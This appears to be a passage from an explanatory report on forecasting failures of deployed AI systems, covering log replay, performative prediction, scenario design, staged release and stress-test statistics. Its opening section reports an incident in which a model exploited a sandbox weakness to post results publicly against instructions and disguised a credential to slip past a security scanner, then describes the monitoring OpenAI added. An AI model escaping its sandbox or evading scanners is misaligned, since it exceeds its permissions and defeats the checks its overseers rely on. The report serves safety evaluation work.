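All these methods estimate the rate of a failure that someone has already thought to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed. The failures came from a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which OpenAI had released only for limited, monitored internal use.

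In one incident, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them to a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then submitted the results to the website. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another incident, the model disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the outcome.

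OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can stop it. OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. The company cautions that the model does not always repeat an action in a replay, partly because the environment is hard to rebuild exactly.

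This case shows that a developer's tests can miss failures that turn up soon after people start using a model. It can't show how common such misses are, because OpenAI, which is describing its own model, gives no failure rates or number of sessions. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the earlier tests included replayed sessions, so the case is not direct evidence that replay fails.

Replay can reveal some new behaviour, as it did when old messages triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. But the sandbox incident would have been hard to reproduce from a log. Earlier models stopped when the sandbox blocked them, so their sessions contain no record of what happens when a model keeps trying. A simulated sandbox would have needed the same weakness as the real one, which nobody had yet found.

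### When the release changes the data

A better assistant may attract harder requests. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. If D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying model θ, developers who replay the log measure the new model's average loss on D(old), although they want to know its average loss on D(new).

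In the earlier support assistant example, replay predicted an error rate of 1.7% for the replacement (1% on simple questions and 8% on tool tasks). Suppose the test environment is accurate this time, but customers discover after release that the replacement handles refunds well, and the share of tool tasks rises to 30%. The developers then tune the replacement for this new mix. The tuned version gets 1.5% of simple questions and 5% of tool tasks wrong, so customers bring it even more tool tasks.

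| Release | Tool tasks in the log | Forecast error rate | Tool tasks after release | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10% | 1.7% | 30% | 3.1% |
| Tuned version | 30% | 2.6% | 50% | 3.3% |

Both forecasts were too low, although the developers correctly measured the error rate on each kind of task. The replacement has a higher overall error rate than the old assistant's 3.0%, despite doing better on both kinds of task. That doesn't make the release a mistake, because customers may be getting help with tasks they used to take elsewhere.

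A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that its own release produces, so retraining on those data would not change it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to such a model under certain conditions. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) explains that a stable model isn't necessarily the best overall, because another model may have a lower loss on the data that its own release would produce.

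The developers could have prepared for the change in this example by reweighting the log to 30% tool tasks, but reweighting can't add new kinds of request or attack. A log of attacks contains only what people tried against the old system. After a release, attackers can drop the methods that fail and develop the ones that work. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their forecasts against people who adapt this way.

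### Designed scenarios

Developers can supplement the log by inventing conditions it doesn't contain. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) argues for this in forecasting. Its main example is the winter storm that hit Texas in February 2021, which raised the demand for heating, froze power plants and disabled sensors in one chain of events. Adding random noise to past data would not produce such a combination.

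One proposal is for each test to consist of recorded data, an explicit operation that alters the data, the parameters of that operation, and a difficulty level. The parameters should be meaningful to an expert, such as how long an outage lasts. They should also combine with one another, describe a cause instead of a statistical pattern, and make the test predictably harder as they increase.

For the support assistant, the operation could be a slow order database that makes a share p of tool tasks fail. The assistant normally makes 4.3 mistakes a day in about 143 conversations, and the staff can correct five a day. If the slow database adds failures only among tool tasks that would have succeeded, the daily number of mistakes becomes about 4.3 + 12.6p, which exceeds five once p is above roughly 6%. The developers take the conversations and normal error rates from the log and add the fault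 themselves. They can then ask the database's engineers whether it is likely to make 6% of tool tasks fail, which is easier to answer than how the assistant will do next year.

Zhao and colleagues expect critics to object that invented failures are less real than historical ones. They reply that a scenario is realistic if it has the right structure, wherever it comes from, and that records of real disasters are too scarce to test every important kind of disaster. This is a good argument for adding designed scenarios, but it holds only if the designer knows the right structure. Nobody at OpenAI could have specified the weakness in the sandbox, because it was unknown. The paper reports no experiment on whether designed scenarios predict failures better than recorded ones.

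Another objection is that developers will tune their models to the published parameters. Zhao and colleagues suggest keeping some combinations secret. They also argue that models can overfit to ordinary benchmarks too, but less visibly.

### Scenarios written by a model

A generative model can write thousands of scenarios that no designer would think of. The main objection is that a model trained on past data recreates a version of the past. One investor quoted in *Fake data can help backtesters, up to a point* fears that generated market histories could be too simplistic and do more harm than good.

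The objection is strongest for a generator trained only on the log. It can recombine refund requests in new ways, but it has no information about a return policy that the shop has not yet introduced. A general language model was trained on far more than the log, so it could write plausible messages in Portuguese or imitate a fraud that other shops have seen. If the assistant fails on such a message, the developers learn that the failure is possible, but not how often it will happen, because the generator's messages are not a random sample of what customers will send.

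Models can also play the customer for a whole conversation and react to new replies, which a recorded customer can't do. The evidence on how well this works is discouraging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more uniform and cooperative. They gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong, the two points where a support assistant is most likely to fail.

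*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Standard checks may not expose a poor simulator. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports a test in which a simulated user was made to give one agent more favourable feedback than the others. This bias changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of three sets of checks detected it.

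### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developers give the new system to a small group first and widen access only if it does well. This produces records of real people reacting to the new system, which neither the log nor an invented scenario can provide. If the developers give the new system to a randomly chosen tenth of customers, they can compare that group's requests with everyone else's. A higher share of tool tasks in the first group would be an effect of the new system, while a rise in both groups would probably have another cause.

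A small release is still a weak test for rare failures. If the service has 10 million conversations a week and 1% of them go to the new system, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 1% chance of appearing that week. Attackers may also need longer than a week to find an attack that works, and may not try until the system is widely available.

The early stages can at least supply current messages for the forecasting methods above. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probability among the messages received so far and using it to estimate how much longer the release can continue at low risk. They expect this to be less vulnerable to distribution shift than a single forecast made before release, because the developers can revise the estimate as new messages arrive.

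## How to build and check a scenario set

Much of the published guidance on stress scenarios comes from banking. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, sets out principles in *Stress testing* (2026). These go back to its *Stress testing principles* (2018), which replaced a set written after the financial crisis exposed weaknesses in banks' tests. Developers of language-model systems have to adapt such guidance themselves. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026) excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, found little systematic practice for testing machine learning systems after deployment.

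### Name the decision, the loss and the horizon

Suppose the company has to decide how many people will correct the support assistant's mistakes in weeks 11 to 20. It has enough staff to correct five mistakes a day and proposes to raise this to eight. The loss is the number of mistakes a day, and the horizon is ten weeks. With 1,000 conversations a week, eight mistakes a day is an error rate of 5.6%.

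The decision that the scenarios will inform comes first because it determines which scenarios are useful. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) points out that planning needs a distribution of possible futures, while a test of robustness needs a distribution of bad ones, and that raw historical data are rarely right for either. The Basel Committee wants a bank's board, or a similarly senior body, to approve the objectives of its stress tests.

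### List what the log leaves out

Resampling can't add a risk that the log lacks, and the gap is easy to miss unless someone writes it down. The Basel Committee asks banks to explain and document any material risk they exclude. A similar list for the assistant would include messages in Portuguese, deliberate attacks, the Christmas season, and wrong replies that no customer reported.

The scenario set should also vary the number of conversations, because the scenarios so far change only their mix. If the trend in tool tasks continues, the assistant will make 6.6 mistakes a day in week 20. A 21% rise in the number of conversations would raise that to eight.

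### Choose what may shift

To isolate the effect of one change, the developers might vary the share of tool tasks while keeping the error rate on each kind of conversation fixed.

*ControlledShifts* (2026) describes a general way to do this for models that predict trajectories. One function labels each recorded scene by a chosen characteristic, and a second uses those labels to decide which scenes to withhold from training for testing. Because all the scenes come from one collection, their format and quality stay the same, and the paper claims that the chosen shift is the only variation. That claim is too strong if other characteristics change along with the chosen one. For example, tool tasks may come more often from business customers, so selecting more tool tasks would also change the mix of customers.

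*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) warns that when a class becomes more or less common in real data, the mix of cases within it usually changes too. To check for this, the developers can compare the tool tasks of weeks 1 to 3 with those of weeks 8 to 10. If the later ones involve different products or longer conversations, the weights should also account for that.

### Set the severity

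Developers can reasonably start with the largest change on record if they measure it over the same length of time as the horizon, because a share can move much further in ten weeks than in one. The support assistant's log is slightly too short to contain a ten-week change, but the share of tool tasks rose by 10 points in the nine weeks from week 1 to week 10. At the same pace, it would rise from 15% in week 10 to 26% in week 20.

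A short log is likely to understate how large a change can be. If past changes and the next one are exchangeable, the next one has a 1/(m + 1) chance of being larger than all m earlier ones. With one past change, that chance is 50%. Two years of data would contain ten separate ten-week changes, which would lower the chance to about 9%. The Basel Committee accepts scenarios that go beyond past events if the historical data do not contain a severe crisis.

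No formula determines how far beyond to go. The developers could ask how much a product launch changed the mix at a similar company. Here they choose 40%, which is also about the value the trend in log-odds would reach by week 20.

A large change in the inputs is not always hard for the model to handle. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for models that approximate engineering simulations, notes that differences in the input parameters alone can give a misleading picture of difficulty. If half of the assistant's simple questions switched from passwords to opening hours, the mix of questions would change a lot, but the error rate might stay the same. Developers should therefore record both the size of each shift and the loss it produces.

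### Build the scenarios

The first three scenarios only reweight the log. The last also changes the error rate on tool tasks, as a new order database might.

| Scenario | Error rate | Mistakes a day | Assumption | What the log supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay of the log | 3.0% | 4.3 | The mix returns to its ten-week average | The whole row, as a description of the past |
| Trend continued to week 20 | 4.6% | 6.6 | The share of tool tasks keeps rising at the same pace, and each kind stays as hard as before | The error rate on each kind and the rise so far |
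| Tool tasks at 40% | 6.0% | 8.6 | Something raises the share to 40%, and each kind stays as hard as before | The error rate on each kind |
| Tool tasks at 40%, with their error rate doubled | 10.8% | 15.4 | Something raises the share to 40% and also makes tool tasks twice as likely to fail | Only the error rate on simple questions |

Only the plain replay can be justified from the log alone, and it is a poor forecast because tool tasks had already reached 15% by week 10. Every other row needs information or judgement from outside the log.

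The Basel Committee also asks for a narrative that explains how each scenario captures a risk, and for the variables in each scenario to be consistent with each other. For example, if the developers attribute the 40% share to a product launch, they should probably raise the number of conversations too.

### Check overlap and effective sample size

Scenarios made by reweighting the log always overlap with it, so overlap is a concern mainly when the target data comes from elsewhere, such as a week of conversations from a trial in Brazil. The developers can train a classifier to tell the trial's conversations from the log's. If the classifier gives a conversation a probability near 1 of coming from the trial, the log probably has nothing similar.

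*Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (2025) uses such classifiers to compare weather data from the present climate with data from altered climates. It summarises the difference by the proxy-A distance:

distance = 2 − 4e, where e is the share of cases that the classifier gets wrong

With equal numbers of cases from each source, the distance is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it is always right. For the scenario with 40% tool tasks, the best possible rule assigns every tool task to the scenario and every simple question to the log. This rule is right 65% of the time, so the distance is 0.6. Doubling the system's error rate on tool tasks leaves the distance at 0.6, because the inputs are the same.

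The effective sample size is about 7,800 for the trend scenario and 5,000 for the 40% scenario. The sample size needed depends on how close the error rate is to the pass mark of 5.6%. The trend scenario's error rate of 4.6% has a 95% interval of about 4.0% to 5.2%, so it is clearly below the mark. The interval for the 40% scenario is 5.2% to 6.8%, so its error rate could be above or below the mark.

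### Refresh the outcome labels

The developers also need to know whether the recorded outcomes are still correct. After the shop shortens its return period, a reply that reviewers marked as right in week 3 may now be wrong. New labels take time because somebody has to check each reply. *RiskBlend* (Srinivasan and Raphael, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts readmission to intensive care, where a physician often needs 10 to 15 minutes to verify one prediction.

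Developers with a small labeling budget should choose which conversations to label based on the scenario. A random sample of 1,000 conversations from the log would contain about 100 tool tasks and give a standard error of 1.3 percentage points for the error rate in the 40% scenario. Grading 600 tool tasks and 400 simple questions instead would reduce the standard error to 0.7 points. A random sample would need nearly 4,000 labels to be as precise.

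Within each group, reviewers can pick doubtful-looking replies more often, as long as the developers weight the results to correct for this. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* tested this combination of grouping and favouring doubtful cases on six data sets. With 50 labels on breast cancer data, favouring doubtful cases without grouping did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combination reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 1.65. But with 80 labels on handwritten digits, favouring doubtful cases alone reduced the error by a factor of 3.4, and the combination reduced it by a factor of only 2.2.

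Srinivasan and Raphael rank cases by signs that an update has changed the model's behaviour on them, such as a large change in the predicted probability. Their ranking found new errors sooner on average than the alternatives in all 80 combinations of data, model and update they tried. This works well for finding faults, but the error rate among the top-ranked cases would be far higher than the rate across all cases.

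Developers can also reuse old labels. Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues (2020), in *Not Your Grandfather's Test Set*, resample a labelled test set so that it resembles new, unlabelled traffic:

1. Combine the test cases with the new ones and sort them into groups by similarity, using the inputs and the model's confidence in each possible answer.
2. Divide each group's share of the new cases by its share of the test cases. The result is the weight of every test case in the group.
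3. Copy test cases in proportion to their weights, and drop those with very small weights.
4. Label a few new cases at a time and add them to the test set. In one version, remove an equal number of old ones.

They tried this on three public data sets and measured how quickly the accuracy estimate improved as they added labels. Their summary score, where lower is better, averaged 192 for the ordinary test set and 106 for the resampled one. It fell to 87 when they also predicted the model's accuracy on new cases from its confidence. Removing old cases worked significantly better than only adding new ones. Depending on the data, their methods needed 80% to 100% fewer labels to estimate accuracy to within about 5 or 6 percentage points.

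That tolerance is larger than the assistant's entire error rate, so its developers should not expect similar savings. The researchers also created the shift by drawing the test set and the new traffic from the same data in different proportions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the correct answers change.

The number of new labels can vary with the amount of drift. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) divides each period's drift by the largest drift so far, then multiplies the result by the maximum labelling rate to set the rate for that period. This reduced the labelled share of network traffic from 0.1% to 0.083% and the F1 score from 0.897 to 0.893. But this method measures drift without new labels, so if the correct answers changed and the inputs did not, it could reduce labelling just when the developers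 needed more. A fixed minimum number of labels would guard against that.

It also helps to record the right answer instead of only marking a reply as wrong. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) notes that, for classifiers, a full label lets a tester judge every candidate model on the same input.

### Freeze the forecasts and pass marks

Before running the scenarios, the developers write down the forecasts, the pass mark and what they will do in each case. Otherwise, they might decide afterwards that 6.0% is close enough to 5.6%. OpenAI's researchers froze their grading prompts for the same reason, and the Federal Reserve's guidance refers to performance thresholds a bank has set in advance.

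Suppose a scenario passes if the upper end of its 95% interval is below 5.6%. The plan for eight mistakes a day then passes if the trend continues, but not if the share of tool tasks reaches 40%. The company might have agreed beforehand to hire enough staff for eight mistakes a day and keep temporary staff available in case the share of tool tasks rises faster than the trend.

### Set an expiry date and the signals that void the test

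The test expires at the end of week 20 at the latest, because no scenario covers a longer period. The developers should discard it earlier if any of these things happens:

- Tool tasks exceed 29% of a week's conversations, which is about the highest share at which the plan would pass.
- The company changes the assistant's model or instructions, the order database or the return policy.
- Reviewers grade 100 randomly chosen tool tasks in a week and find 20 or more wrong.

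If the error rate on tool tasks stays at 12%, the last signal has a 1.5% chance of a false alarm each week, or about 14% over ten weeks. If the error rate doubles, the signal has an 85% chance of going off in the first full week. Whether that is a good balance depends on how much work it takes to repeat the test and how much harm an overloaded staff would cause. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) includes this trade-off in its rule for retraining a model, weighing sensitivity to real drift against the burden of needless updates.

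Reviewers have to grade these tool tasks promptly. If the developers relied on complaints that take three weeks to arrive, the alarm would be three weeks late. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) notes that its method assumes correct labels arrive soon after each batch, which often isn't true.

### Backtest the set

The backtest from the end of week 5 can also check the scenario set as a whole. No resampled week could have more than 9.4% tool tasks, but the shares in the next five weeks were 10.6%, 11.7%, 12.8%, 13.9% and 15.0%, all outside the set. If the ten weeks were exchangeable, there would be a 1 in 252 chance of the five highest shares all coming last.

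A designer who saw this would add a trend scenario. Weeks 6 to 10 would be the reason for adding it, so they can't also be used to test it, and the first real test would be week 11.

The developers should check how many later weeks fall inside the set, how wide its range is, and whether it would have led to the right decision. The width matters because a set that ranged from no tool tasks to 100% would include every possible week and be useless for planning. As an example of the decision check, the highest rate in weeks resampled at the end of week 5 would have been 4.2 mistakes a day. A company that hired for that rate would have been short of staff by week 10, which had 5.0 mistakes a day.

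Developers with a longer record can repeat the exercise. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a model on loans issued up to the end of 2009 and tests it on each year from 2010 to 2018. Any change made after one year's results applies only to later years.

Researchers can also compare a stress test with several real shifts at once. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulates a change in the scanner or in the patients' sex and compares the results with those on real images from the other scanner or sex. In one group of chest X-ray tests, the method correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in 83% of cases, and its average error was smaller than that of the standard stress tests. Both measures are useful for checking a scenario set, because a forecast can have the right direction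 and still be much too small.

### Recent or long windows

A short window of recent data is less out of date, but a long one is less noisy. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, express this as a bound on the error of an average over the last k periods:

error ≤ (largest difference between the true average now and in any of those periods) + (random error, which usually shrinks as k grows)

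Neither term is known, so their method estimates both from the data and picks the window with the smallest sum. They used it to choose between prediction models and compared it with fixed windows. The best fixed window was 64 weeks for the share of machine learning preprints that concern deep learning, which changed slowly, and 4 months for apartment prices in Dubai, which changed more abruptly. Their method came close to the best fixed window for the apartments, but its excess error on the preprints was about 40% higher than the best window's. It also doesn't use trends or seasons, which they leave to future work. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) uses wavelets, a signal-processing tool that can separate changes from noise, so it doesn't have to choose a window.

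Different parts of one scenario can need different windows. The last two weeks give the best estimate of the assistant's present share of tool tasks, with a typical error of about 1.0 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for one week and 1.3 for three. The error rate on tool tasks has not changed, so the developers should use all ten weeks to estimate it. This gives a standard error of 1.0 points, compared with 2.7 for week 10 alone.

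### Worst case or plausible case

The worst possible mix for the assistant is all tool tasks, which would produce about 17 mistakes a day. No manager would hire staff for that mix, and the Basel Committee asks for scenarios that are severe but plausible. However, people tend to judge plausibility by what they have already seen.

A reverse stress test helps here. Like the stability measure of Namkoong and colleagues, it starts from the bad outcome, in this case more than eight mistakes a day. If the error rate on tool tasks stays at 12%, the share of tool tasks would have to exceed 36% to produce that outcome. But if the share follows the trend to 26%, the error rate would only have to rise to about 16%. That is a much smaller change than the doubling in the last row of the table, and the developers might never have tested it.

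A sensible compromise is to set pass marks on plausible scenarios and use reverse tests to find scenarios that nobody has considered.

### One score or a profile

An error rate treats every mistake as equally bad. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, instead run each task many times, estimate the probability pᵢ of each kind of response, and assign it a cost Cᵢ:

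expected loss = Σ pᵢ·Cᵢ

Suppose a wrong answer to a simple question costs the company $2 and a mistake in a tool task costs $40. The expected loss per conversation is $0.52 in the log and $1.94 when tool tasks make up 40% of conversations, so the loss nearly quadruples while the error rate only doubles.

How heavily to weigh each mistake is a matter of judgement. Garcia-Lorite and Merino warn that rare responses may never appear in the sample. An average can also hide a rare disaster among many minor mistakes. Reporting the full range of results avoids this, but gives the developers more chances to pick a favourable number. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing medical risk models, offers a good compromise by naming one measure in advance for the formal test and reporting the others only as description.

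### How many scenarios to try

If the developers try enough scenarios, one will look bad by chance. Suppose they split the log at random into 100 groups of 100 conversations, and the true error rate is 3% in every group. The worst group will have an observed error rate of about 8% on average. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that many common measures of the differences between groups are too high for this reason, even when a model does equally well on every group. It also finds that ordinary bootstrap intervals often miss the true value, so they do not solve the problem.

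The simplest protection is to search for bad scenarios in one half of the log and measure them again in the other half. This also avoids the error that Thams and colleagues found when they searched and measured with the same weighted data. However, splitting the log leaves fewer cases for each step.

Another approach is to widen the margin of error. Cherian and Candès, in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), test for performance gaps in many groups at once. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) explains that they use a bootstrap to produce bounds that hold for all the groups together. A 95% upper bound is about 1.6 standard errors above the estimate for a single scenario, but it has to be about 3.3 standard errors above each estimate to hold for 100 independent scenarios together. The bound for the 40% scenario would rise from 6.7% to 7.4%. Scenarios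 made from one log overlap, so the margin needed would be somewhat smaller.

Developers who only want a list of scenarios to investigate can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms on the list. They calculate a p-value for each of m scenarios and sort the scenarios by p-value, smallest first. They then find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05·k/m, and investigate the first k scenarios. The procedure needs accurate p-values. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applied it to 26 simulated groups with four tests, and two of the tests still produced far too many false alarms.

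A test on a small group can also easily miss a real problem. *KAISEN* therefore doesn't test groups below a minimum size, and for the others it reports the smallest difference it could have detected. For the assistant, a scenario that depends on two conversations about a new product belongs on the list of things the log leaves out, whatever its error rate.
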